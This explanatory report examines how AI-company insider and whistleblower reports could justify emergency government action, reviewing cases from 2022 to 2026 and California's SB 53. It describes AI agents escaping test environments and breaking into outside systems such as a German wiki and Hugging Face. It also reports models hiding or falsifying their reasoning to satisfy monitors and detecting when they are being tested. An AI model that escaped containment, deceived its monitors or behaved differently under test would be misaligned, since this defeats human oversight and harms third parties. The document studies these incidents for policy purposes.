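# Insider and whistleblower reports as evidence for emergency action against AI developers

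## What is an insider report, and what is emergency action?

An insider report is information about a company's conduct or systems from someone who learned it by working there. The insider may give it to a manager, to an official or to the public. A whistleblower is an insider who reports suspected danger or wrongdoing to someone able to act on it. In artificial intelligence, the reports that bear most on public safety come from staff at frontier developers, the handful of companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among them, that train the most capable general-purpose models. (California's SB 53, a 2025 law on AI safety, counts a company as a frontier developer once it has begun training a model with more than 10^26 computing operations.)

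A government that receives such a report may want to act at once. It may order the company to keep its records, let inspectors in or stop training a model, possibly before the company has had a chance to answer. The official who signs the order may have little evidence beyond one employee's word.

### Why regulators depend on insiders

A developer builds a model in a training run, which uses thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and then tests what the model can do. It does all of this on computers it owns or rents. Outsiders learn about a model mainly after its release, when customers complain, researchers probe it and journalists write about it. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that a model used only inside the company produces no such signals. They contrast this with nuclear power, where US government inspectors work on site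 and can read monitoring data as it comes in, and with medicines, where a manufacturer must file its trial plans and results with the regulator before and during testing.

AI regulators get much less. Under the California and New York laws that Kwon and Casper examined, large developers send the state quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, without the underlying test data. Neither law provides for independent checks of these summaries. A federal bill introduced in 2025 would let officials demand a developer's code, training data and model weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). To use that power, officials would need to know which company to ask and what to ask for, and an insider could tell them.

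American law leaves AI companies much of the choice about what to disclose. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, explain that a developer who sees alarming behaviour in testing may have no clear duty to tell the public unless the behaviour has exposed personal data, hurt consumers, affected investors or triggered an industry-specific reporting rule. Companies can also withhold information as trade secrets. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues for whistleblowing in AI largely on the grounds that intellectual property law keeps crucial information from outsiders, and that whistleblowers have proved effective in other fields where one side held most of the facts.

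Even figures that sound like the findings of an investigation may come from the company itself. After OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) engaged in unauthorised activity in 2026, the public learned from the company's own blog post that it had alerted more than 100 organisations, according to *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity* (Geo News, 2026). Koch and colleagues, who help AI whistleblowers and write as their advocates, argue in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026) that a company left to police itself will publish what suits it and withhold the rest.

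Outsiders can sometimes discover an incident without an insider's report. In August 2026 outside researchers discovered that OpenAI's agents had taken over a German programmers' wiki. They could do so because the agents wrote on a public website, and would have found nothing if the agents had stayed on OpenAI's own network. People inside OpenAI had known for weeks before the news came out, according to the Reuters account in Geo News' *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (2026). Euronews' *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki* (2026) reports that the company then admitted its incident reporting needed to improve.

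A lack of insider reports, on the other hand, is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. Kwon and Casper note that before reporting a problem, an employee has to recognise it, understand that a regulator would care about it and accept a risk to their career.

### The forms a report takes

Many reports begin as internal warnings, such as a message to a manager or a complaint to the company's safety team. Beri and Baker (2026), in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, traced cases from 1978 to 2020 and found that half of the whistleblowers first told someone inside an organisation, while at least 83% made their last report to someone outside. A written internal warning can show a regulator what the employee believed on a given date, perhaps before any dispute over a dismissal could have influenced their account. Beri and Baker drew their cases from lists of well-known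 whistleblowers whose reports had got through, so their figures don't show how many internal warnings go no further.

When a complaint is confidential, the official who receives it knows who sent it, but the company does not. The advantage is that the official can ask the sender exactly what they saw, on which system, and who else saw it. If the complaint is anonymous, the official needs a way to write back to ask these questions.

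A leaked document puts officials in nearly the opposite position. They can examine it without trusting the person who passed it on, and a genuine incident log contains details that no one would recall from memory. But the leaker chose the document, perhaps over others that point the other way, and may be unreachable. The source of the Panama Papers, the 2016 leak about offshore companies, has stayed anonymous, and Beri and Baker could not establish whether that person was an insider. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), the expert study that preceded SB 53, mentions that disclosures can隐 expose trade secrets and be misused to compromise security, two concerns that any reporting procedure has to take into account. Both are stronger objections to a public leak than to a complaint to one official.

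In a public resignation letter, a named person stakes their career on a warning that can reach a very large audience. When the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026, his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to an Associated Press story published by ABC7 New York, *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Such a letter may be less useful to an investigator than to the public, because departing staff often still owe their old employer confidentiality, which discourages them from giving dates, systems and names that an investigator could follow up. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) expressed alarm about the whole industry, but the incidents in the letter were already public.

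### An invented case

Suppose an engineer who maintains the training systems at a frontier developer in California makes a confidential complaint to the state. The engineer says that a new model, still in training, got out of the company's closed network and reached other people's computers. The company found out and did not report it. It has since put up new barriers, but the engineer thinks they will not hold the model and that something worse will happen if training continues.

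The engineer read the network logs on a screen and has brought no copy. As far as the engineer knows, nobody has been harmed. The training run is continuing. The state has heard nothing from anyone else, and the company does not know about the complaint.

The case is plausible because in the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that their models had broken out of testing environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems.

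### Four kinds of claim

The engineer has made four claims, and they differ in what could show them to be true or false.

The engineer's claim that the model reached outside computers is about an observed event, which would have happened at a particular time and should have left traces. The company's network logs could confirm it, but records on the machines at the other end would be better evidence because the company does not control them. The researchers who exposed the wiki takeover worked from traces of this sort. They had more than 15,000 public edits, many of them under names that pointed to OpenAI, and server logs that led back to data centres OpenAI sometimes uses. In the invented case, a complete set of logs with no outward connection would refute the engineer, as would proof that the traffic came from something other than the model. Missing logs would neither confirm nor refute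 the claim. Officials also need to distinguish an event from how people describe it. One outside expert called part of the wiki activity a hacking attempt, but OpenAI disputed that description, and server logs could not have settled the disagreement.

The engineer's claim that the company failed to report the escape is a claim that it broke a rule. The state can check its own files for a report from the company, but it must also determine whether any rule required one. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, but a loss of control over a model counts as one only if it causes death or injury. If the escape caused neither and fits none of the law's other categories, the company may not have broken the law, even if the engineer's account of what happened is accurate.

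Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter in 2024 asking for a right to warn about advanced AI. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) observe in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that these laws did not help the signers, because the dangers they feared were not yet illegal.

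The engineer's claim that the new barriers will not hold the model is a technical judgement. Logs of the earlier escape cannot settle it, because the new barriers did not exist then. Specialists can get better evidence by putting the model behind the same barriers in a sealed copy of the network and seeing whether it gets out. An escape would prove the engineer right, but repeated failures to escape would only make the claim less likely to be true, since the testers may have given the model too little time or the wrong tools. The testers also need the version now in use. Kwon and Casper describe how companies can keep retraining their internal models on company data and connecting them to other systems, so results from last month's model may not apply to today's.

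The claim that something worse will happen if training continues is a forecast, and nothing available today can confirm it. Public resignation letters consist largely of forecasts. Coxon warned that some people in AI development believe AI could threaten human life by the end of the decade, and Benton warned that humanity may not survive the arrival of systems smarter than any person. An official can examine the reasons behind a forecast, ask whether well-informed people with nothing to gain from it agree, and check how the forecaster's earlier predictions turned out. If the forecast has a date, the official can also wait to see whether it comes true. These checks are slow and poorly suited to an emergency. Benton asked for fuller disclosure, stricter incident reporting and independent assessment, which require standing rules and could not be achieved by a single order against one company.

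An insider may be right about one claim and wrong about another. Someone who reads network logs every day is a good witness to what the logs contained, but a weaker one on how a model would behave behind untested barriers. The same person may have no expertise in what the law requires.

### The range of emergency action

An emergency order is an official order that takes effect before the company has seen the evidence and answered it in a full hearing. Such orders range from a letter that does the company almost no harm to one that could make it lose its place in the market.

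| Measure | What the company must do | What the company loses if the report is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Order to preserve records | Keep logs, messages and saved copies of the model | Some storage and staff time |
| Demand for information | Hand over named documents, or answer questions, by a deadline | Legal costs, and some control over its secrets |
| Inspection | Let officials or their experts examine systems and question staff | Working time, and more control over its secrets |
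| Pause of a few days | Stop a named activity while officials check the claim | Idle chips and a short delay |
| Open-ended halt | Stop training or deployment until the state agrees to a restart | Revenue, investors' confidence, possibly its lead over rivals |

Requiring a company to preserve records, answer questions or admit inspectors gets the state evidence, but it lets the training run continue and doesn't make the model safer in the meantime. Officials already use some of these tools on AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an investigative subpoena to OpenAI in the autumn of 2026. A company can usually contest a subpoena in court before complying, but a subpoena becomes an emergency measure when its deadline falls before a court could hear the objection.

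Short pauses also have precedents, though the companies imposed them on themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic both suspended some of their model evaluations in the summer of 2026, and OpenAI briefly paused part of its training. So a developer can stop and start again, but it is less certain that it could do so as easily if an outsider ordered the pause at a time the developer had not chosen.

Whoever drafts a stop order must also specify which activity it covers. Withdrawing a released model affects customers as well as the developer, while halting training mainly affects the developer. Internal use falls somewhere between deployment and training. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI wrote about 90% of the company's internal code, and they observe that a model can move from experiment to daily work without a distinct moment of deployment. An order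 that halts only "training" might leave such a model running. No halt of any kind would deal with whatever the model in the invented case had already left on other people's computers.

### Why acting before a hearing raises the stakes

A hearing can expose mistakes in a report. The company might produce the signed plan for an authorised test, or show that the engineer had read the logs of a different system. If the state acts before a hearing, it may act on such a mistake, and the company bears the loss immediately and may never be compensated.

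Waiting is also risky. While lawyers prepare for a hearing, the model's training continues, routine deletion may remove the logs, and the model may escape again if the engineer is right. Officials can lift a mistaken pause in an afternoon, but they may be unable to undo a second escape.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes an "evidence dilemma" in AI policy. Governments may entrench rules that do not work if they respond too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they delay. The paper is concerned with legislation, where the decision can take years. In an emergency, an official has to resolve the same dilemma within days, after hearing only one side.

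Errors also affect later reports. Beri and Baker argue that if false tips succeed often enough, companies have less reason to obey the law, because obeying it won't protect them, and that ignoring true tips discourages others from coming forward. They are writing about financial penalties, but a halt in training can hurt a developer at least as much as a fine. A state risks very little by ordering a company to preserve records, whether the report is true or false, but an open-ended halt may leave the company's chips idle until it can prove that something never happened.

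## What have AI insiders reported, and what became of their claims?

Few insider reports about AI are public. The earliest is a Google engineer's claim about a chatbot in 2022, and the latest are warnings from staff at Anthropic and OpenAI in November 2026. Most of these insiders spoke to managers or journalists, and hardly any went to a regulator first. Officials can still learn from their claims, because later documents and events have shown whether some of them were true.

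### Blake Lemoine and LaMDA (2022)

Blake Lemoine worked in Google's responsible AI group. In the autumn of 2021 he began testing LaMDA, a system for building chatbots that Google had not yet released, to see whether it produced hateful or discriminatory language. After months of conversations with LaMDA, he concluded that it was sentient, meaning it had feelings and experiences. He sent executives a document arguing this in April 2022. Google put him on paid leave in June for breaking its confidentiality rules. The Washington Post published his story a few days later, and Google dismissed him in July.

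Nobody disputed Lemoine's access or the authenticity of his main document, a transcript of him and a collaborator talking with LaMDA. But the transcript was poor evidence that LaMDA was sentient. The two had assembled it from several conversations and edited it. Early on, Lemoine told LaMDA he assumed it would like more people at Google to know that it was sentient, and a system trained to continue a conversation plausibly will tend to go along with such a remark. According to the Post, he had reached his view as a priest, not a scientist, and then looked for experimental proof.

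Google replied that ethicists and technologists had reviewed Lemoine's concerns and found that the evidence didn't support them. Most outside researchers who commented agreed with Google. Scientists had no accepted test for sentience in a machine, so even an inspector with full access to LaMDA could not have confirmed that it was sentient. Lemoine said he had given documents to a US senator's office, but the documents were about alleged religious discrimination at Google. He did not allege any danger to the public that an emergency order could have averted.

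### The Q* letter (2023)

In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and reinstated him within five days. Reuters then reported that several OpenAI researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The discovery came from a project called Q* ("Q star"), in which a model had learned to solve some mathematics problems at the level of schoolchildren. Its developers took this as a sign of much stronger reasoning to come.

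Two people had told Reuters about the letter. Reuters had not seen a copy, and the researchers said to have written it did not answer its questions. According to Reuters, OpenAI acknowledged the project and a letter in a message to its staff. But a source soon told The Verge, a technology publication, that the board had never received a letter about such a breakthrough.

A law firm that reviewed Altman's dismissal for OpenAI concluded in March 2024 that the board had not acted out of concern about product safety or the pace of development. That is evidence against the claim that the letter led to his dismissal, but it leaves open whether anyone sent such a letter. The project was real. Reuters reported in 2024 that OpenAI had renamed it Strawberry, and in September of that year OpenAI released o1, a model from that line of work that was much better at mathematics than its predecessors. The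 researchers were right that they had found something important. The public then used o1 without any catastrophe, so the discovery was not an immediate danger in the form OpenAI released.

The 2023 Reuters story gave regulators an anonymous description of a letter containing its writers' opinion of a test result. A regulator could have demanded the board's correspondence and established within days whether the letter existed and what its writers had observed, but none announced such a demand.

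### The Right to Warn letter (2024)

In June 2024, thirteen insiders, six of them anonymous, signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wanted companies to drop contracts that forbid criticism, create an anonymous way to raise concerns with boards, regulators and independent experts, and promise not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, three of the best-known researchers in the field, endorsed the letter (New York Post, 2024).

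The signers described risks in general terms and gave almost no incidents, a gap Platformer noted in its headline, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*. A guest on PBS objected that the signers were stressing hypothetical dangers while deepfakes and AI impersonation were already hurting people. One signer, Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on forecasting at OpenAI, estimated a 70% chance that advanced AI would destroy or severely harm humanity. He also estimated a 50% chance that researchers would achieve artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across most mental work, by 2027. Nobody can check the first estimate in time to act on the result, and whether the second event happens will be weak evidence about whether 50% was the right figure.

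More specific allegations came out around the time of the letter. The New York Times' *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a ‘Reckless’ Race for Dominance* introduced a group of nine current and former OpenAI employees who accused the company of putting profits and growth first. Kokotajlo told the newspaper that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 on users in India without approval from the safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft at first denied that the tests had used the model, then looked again and confirmed his account. Documents also supported the complaint about contracts. In May 2024 the news site Vox had published OpenAI's exit papers, which showed that departing employees could lose their shares if they refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped the terms.

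Another allegation followed in July, when three people told the Washington Post, in a story reprinted by the Sun Journal, that OpenAI had rushed its safety team through tests of a new model, GPT-4 Omni, to meet a May launch date. The company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. One of the three said "We basically failed at the process," which The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly "squeezed" through safety testing for GPT-4 Omni* also quotes. OpenAI denied cutting corners. Both sides accepted that the tests had taken about a week, but they disagreed over whether that was enough. That is a technical judgement, and no law set a minimum. OpenAI had promised the White House rigorous testing, but the promise was voluntary.

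Five US senators responded to these reports in July 2024 by writing to Altman with questions about safety and the treatment of critics. California's SB 53 later included some of what insiders had requested in their open letter, such as an anonymous channel for reporting concerns.

### The OpenAI emails and the Hugging Face break-ins (2026)

In the best-documented case so far, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives in the months before July 2026. They worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, either to find out how capable the models were or to keep them secure. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could be released on time. The New York Times saw the messages and described them at the end of September, in a report republished as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned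 it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). The two employees, who were anonymous because they lacked permission to talk, also told the Times that OpenAI had added no security measures in response.

In July, OpenAI was measuring how well two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model used only internally, could attack computer systems. Agents running on the models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. They also attacked OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI had not intended any of this, and said the agents were trying to solve the test problems.

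OpenAI's own investigation supports much of what the employees had written. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI acknowledged that it had switched off certain safeguards during the tests to measure what the models could really do. It also found that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. The company had a reason to remove some protections, since testers learn little about the skill of a model that refuses to attempt an attack, but that reason does not justify monitoring the model less closely.

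*OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several signs in its test data that its models were exploiting security flaws and leaving their test environments. *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company noticed such escapes in late May and let the test continue, and that it now accepts that acting on earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach.

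The two employees were largely right about a fact they were in a position to know. Nothing in the Times' description of the emails suggests that they predicted a break-in at another company. Their claim that OpenAI added no protections afterwards rests on their word, although the company's list of planned repairs, which includes more monitoring of tests, is consistent with that claim. The employees sent their warning before the incident, so they could not have shaped it to match, and the executives' reply shows that they received it.

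OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri told the Times that the company was committed to safety, took every report and concern seriously, had internal channels for raising them, and acted promptly when outside researchers reported flaws. He conceded that its safety work had to improve faster, and said OpenAI had slowed some of its AI development and was changing how it ran research and testing. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the Times report, gives this reply at length and includes no denial that the emails existed or that executives had answered as the Times described.

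Other employees had complained about security for years. Before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, some staff were already telling OpenAI's leaders and board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could access sensitive information about its technology, according to five people cited in Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026). Some left those conversations thinking that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

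Independent researchers told the Times that in 2026 they had found flaws through which they could read OpenAI employees' internal messages, and others that would have exposed the company's code and users' chats. This is good evidence for the employees' complaint because it does not depend on their word. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. Former employees told Reuters that they were not surprised. The device shows that someone wanted to listen and either got into the building or had help from a person inside, but it is weak evidence about the company's computer security in 2022.

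No official could have acted on the emails before July, because they went only to executives. A regulator who had received them in the spring would have had a dated document, two people to interview, and a claim an inspector could test by asking which alarms were switched on and who was reading them. Official inquiries began after the damage, as did a dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers. *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (Huo, 2026) reported both sides of that dispute.

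### Jacob Coxon's resignation (2026)

Jacob Coxon announced on 8 September 2026 that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing towards AI that improves itself and of "gambling with our lives", and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He offered no documents. According to Kanchwala (2026), in *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, he had spent three years at the two companies researching pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. Only the last four months were at Anthropic.

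Coxon was more guarded in an interview the next day than he had been in his posts. He told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead of its rivals, but that he feared it would because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. His resignation gave officials no evidence of a broken rule or a hidden incident.

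Coxon's warning did contain a claim that others could check. He said that models detect when someone is testing them, and described this as a daily fact of his work. An OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, made a similar observation that month, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). If they are right, a model's good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

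Coxon's other checkable claim was about what his colleagues believed. Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called Coxon "correct" and wrote that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Samuel Marks, another Anthropic employee, wrote that AI developers thought their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years. Both men still worked there. Their posts are good evidence that Coxon had not invented the belief, though two people are too few to show how common it is. The posts add less support for the forecast itself, since all three men had worked with similar models and probably knew the same arguments.

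Sceptics suspected a sales pitch. AI companies have themselves talked up the dangers of their technology, and the Associated Press noted that some critics see this as a way of making the products seem all-powerful. Coxon replied that he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value because he had left two months before any of his shares there would have vested. He still owned shares in OpenAI, but he had accused that company too. What he gave up makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, but it isn't evidence that he is right about the future.

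Dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, called for action. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, described a rush of proposals. Representative Ted Lieu promoted an existing bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar planned a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, and Senator Ruben Gallego wanted a special committee. Among Republicans, Representative Anna Paulina Luna asked for a special session, and Senator Ted Cruz pointed to a bill on catastrophic risks that he was writing with colleagues from both parties. Representative Nathaniel Moran wanted Congress to act but warned against haste.

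The leaders of the House showed no such urgency, with four working days left before the midterm elections. The top Democrat on one committee told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong", and added that people who make extreme predictions usually damage their credibility. This lawmaker was right to want more evidence for an extreme claim than for an ordinary one. But Coxon's tone had no bearing on whether models could recognise a test, and a committee could have investigated that without accepting his forecast.

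Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei responded within days by calling for slower development, according to NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026). President Trump called the demand for a slowdown a "hoax" that would weaken the United States against China.

New York's City Council invited Coxon to a hearing on 5 October, along with Kokotajlo and a former Google DeepMind researcher, Alex Turner. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send people after the speaker's office warned that it could subpoena them, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). One of the bills before the council would give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports. Coxon's resignation had prompted lawmakers to propose general rules, none of which depended on whether he had seen anything improper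 at Anthropic.

### Fears about unreleased models (November 2026)

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published on 24 November 2026, reported the views of more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Mills that both companies had models far more powerful than anything on sale, that these models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that many employees no longer thought their companies could release them safely. Some models hid their reasoning or wrote a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

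The sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could solve the control problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The companies were also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only, which would not help if the danger is that a model escapes during testing.

Public evidence supports parts of the account. An Anthropic mathematician had used an unreleased version of Claude, the company's model, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem that had stood for more than 150 years, so the claim about power was sound. The Hugging Face break-ins and similar incidents at other developers show that companies had already failed to contain some unreleased models, but not that containment is impossible, since OpenAI had left some of its safeguards off. The claim about false reasoning could in principle be tested by comparing what a model writes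 with what it then does, but the models and records are inside the companies.

Neither company contradicted its employees in the replies that Mills printed. OpenAI pointed to new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson agreed that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and said the company had delayed training a recent model to improve security.

The two dozen people Mills described as familiar with the debates could include both researchers who ran the tests and colleagues who only heard about them, so how much they corroborate depends on what each of them saw. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter by the three dismissed researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, says that 394 OpenAI employees had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier", which is another sign that concern was widespread. A regulator would still have to find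 the few people who had watched a particular model escape or deceive its monitors.

### Which claims held up?

The cases are easier to compare when each reporter's claims are separated, because several people were right about one thing and unproven on another.

| Claim | Kind of claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| LaMDA was sentient (2022) | Judgement with no accepted test | Google and most outside experts rejected the evidence |
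| OpenAI had made an important advance called Q* (2023) | Observed fact and technical judgement | Right: OpenAI later released a model from the project |
| A letter about Q* helped to bring about Altman's dismissal (2023) | Observed event | Doubtful: the law firm's review points the other way |
| Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without approval (2024) | Observed event and breach of an internal rule | Right: Microsoft confirmed it after a denial |
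| OpenAI tested GPT-4 Omni too hastily (2024) | Technical judgement | Both sides accept the one-week timetable but dispute whether it was enough |
| OpenAI monitored its models poorly during tests (2026) | Observed fact and technical judgement | Largely right, on OpenAI's own findings |
| AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade (2026) | Forecast | Open |
| Companies cannot reliably contain their unreleased models (2026) | Technical judgement | Real escapes support it, but outsiders cannot test the newest models |

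Insiders were most accurate about things they had seen at work. When outsiders eventually got evidence about a specific event or practice, it mostly supported the insider's account. The doubtful claim about Altman's dismissal came from people describing a letter that Reuters never saw and a decision that the board made in private. Lemoine had all the access he needed, but no amount of access could support his conclusion.

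Evidence mattered more than the number of people making a claim. Two employees with dated emails gave outsiders more to check than two dozen people without documents. The emails could not settle everything, but they established what the employees had warned about and when, which companies usually dispute first.

In the confirmed cases, proof often came from the company. Microsoft corrected its own denial, and OpenAI published the report that confirmed its employees' worries about monitoring. Both did so after the event and at a time of their choosing. A company's denial is therefore weak evidence in the first days, when the people answering may not have checked the facts. An official worried about a running model cannot count on a correction arriving in time. No regulator is known to have issued an emergency order because of these reports, so the record contains no example of such an order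 proving justified or mistaken.

### The reports that never became public

This table is not a sound basis for estimating how often AI insiders are right. Journalists choose which stories to publish, and a careful newspaper drops a tip it cannot confirm, so false reports that editors rejected are missing from the table. The public cases therefore probably make insiders look more reliable than the people who would write to a regulator.

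Hindsight also affects which warnings get reported. The emails to OpenAI's executives became news because the break-ins followed. Employees at large companies send many warnings, and some must concern dangers that never materialised. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how many similar warnings its executives received in the same months, or how many they answered by fixing the problem. Those they fixed would have given reporters little to write about.

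People withhold other true warnings because they are afraid. Korbak and colleagues wrote that the way OpenAI handled their dismissal had made former coworkers afraid to raise concerns as they used to. Those dismissed have a stake in the dispute, but if they are right, fewer reports will enter the public record after October 2026 for reasons unrelated to how safe the models are.

Missing false reports make the average insider look more accurate, and missing true ones make the companies look safer. An agency could correct for the missing false reports by logging every report it receives and counting how many its investigators confirm, but it would still know nothing about the warnings that employees decided not to send.

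## Who may report dangers at an AI company, and to whom?

Starting in January 2027, California's attorney general must send the legislature and the governor a yearly anonymized summary of the insider reports the office has reviewed. The summary will include only reports made under SB 53 by "covered employees", a group that may leave out much of a company's staff.

Anyone can write to a regulator about an AI company. Whistleblower laws protect some of these people from punishment by their employers, but usually only for reports on certain subjects to certain recipients. Officials may use tips from people without protection, though those people have more reason to stay silent. Protection doesn't show that a report is true, because it also covers people who had good reason to believe a report that turned out to be wrong.

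### Reporting a breach of the law

California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code, applies to employees in every industry. An employer may not retaliate against an employee who tells a government agency or a manager about something the employee has reasonable cause to believe breaks the law. The employee does not have to prove that the law was broken.

SB 53 made this older law far more useful to AI staff by making several safety failures violations of law. The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires a frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety plan, called a frontier AI framework. The developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and tell the state about certain incidents. It may not make materially false statements about catastrophic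 risk, although the act exempts statements made in good faith and on reasonable grounds. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any employee may report a failure in these duties, so an accountant who discovers a false safety statement has the same protection as a safety researcher.

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports an accusation made in September 2026 by a watchdog group, the Midas Project. The group said OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including for loss of control, and had not done so. Outsiders can see that a company has not published an assessment, but an employee might also know whether the company ever carried it out.

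Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that enforcement has to rely on whistleblowers' tips, press reports and the attorney general's suspicions. How much an employee can report depends on what the company chose to promise, and it is hard to show that a company has broken a vague framework. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's analysis of the bill says developers need only explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, without meeting any particular standard.

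These duties apply only to companies above SB 53's computing threshold. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI could identify only two such companies from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and only OpenAI had enough revenue to face the stricter duties. Later training runs have probably put other companies above the threshold. Outsiders have to estimate how much computing a company has used, but an engineer who runs its training systems may know.

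### Reporting a danger that breaks no law

An employee who fears a disaster may not be able to name a law that anyone has broken. For this situation, SB 53 added section 1107.1 to the Labor Code, which lets covered employees report that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. Covered employees are only those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

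The Institute for Law & AI thinks courts may have to decide who is covered. They could limit coverage to safety team members who work on catastrophic risks, or extend it to everyone with some responsibility for information security, because unauthorised access to a model's weights can be a critical safety incident.

The wording of the act gives the broad reading some support. Its staff protections count unauthorised access to the weights even if it causes only a loss of property, but its reporting rules for companies count such access only if it causes death or injury. Staff who guard the weights against a costly theft could therefore be covered employees even though the company would not have to report the theft. The mismatch may be left over from late bargaining. San Francisco Public Press, a local news outlet, reported that the final version no longer required companies to report code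 theft unless it caused physical harm.

A catastrophic risk must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A fall in share value does not count as property damage.

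Luskin (2025) argues in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* that whistleblowers would have to show a foreseeable and material risk, which demands more than a good-faith belief. This overstates the burden a little, because the employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists. Still, it is hard to have reasonable cause for such a specific belief about a technology whose failures nobody can predict well.

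### Where a report can go

A covered employee may take a report under section 1107.1 to the attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over the employee, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin finds it unclear whether "the Attorney General" means California's or the federal one. It probably means California's, because the same section lets employees use a hotline run by the state attorney general, and the federal attorney general would already count as a federal authority. It is less clear that an employee may report to a member of Congress, as both Luskin and the Institute for Law & AI note.

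The list leaves out the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (OES), the state's disaster agency, although companies must send their incident reports there. An employee can still tell OES about a breach of the law, because section 1102.5 allows reports to any government agency. The agency's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page also describes a confidential online portal, open to the public as well as developers. The person reporting gives the date of the incident, a short description, why it qualifies and whether it involved a model in internal use. OES must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public, so it could lawfully leave an insider's report unread.

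California does not explicitly protect an employee who goes to the press, even when the danger is imminent. Many of the best-known warnings about AI, including Coxon's posts, took a form that California's SB 53 does not cover.

Large frontier developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel with a lower standard of belief. A covered employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it. The belief must be honest but need not rest on strong grounds. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and any action it has taken. It must also share, at least once a quarter, the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in a report.

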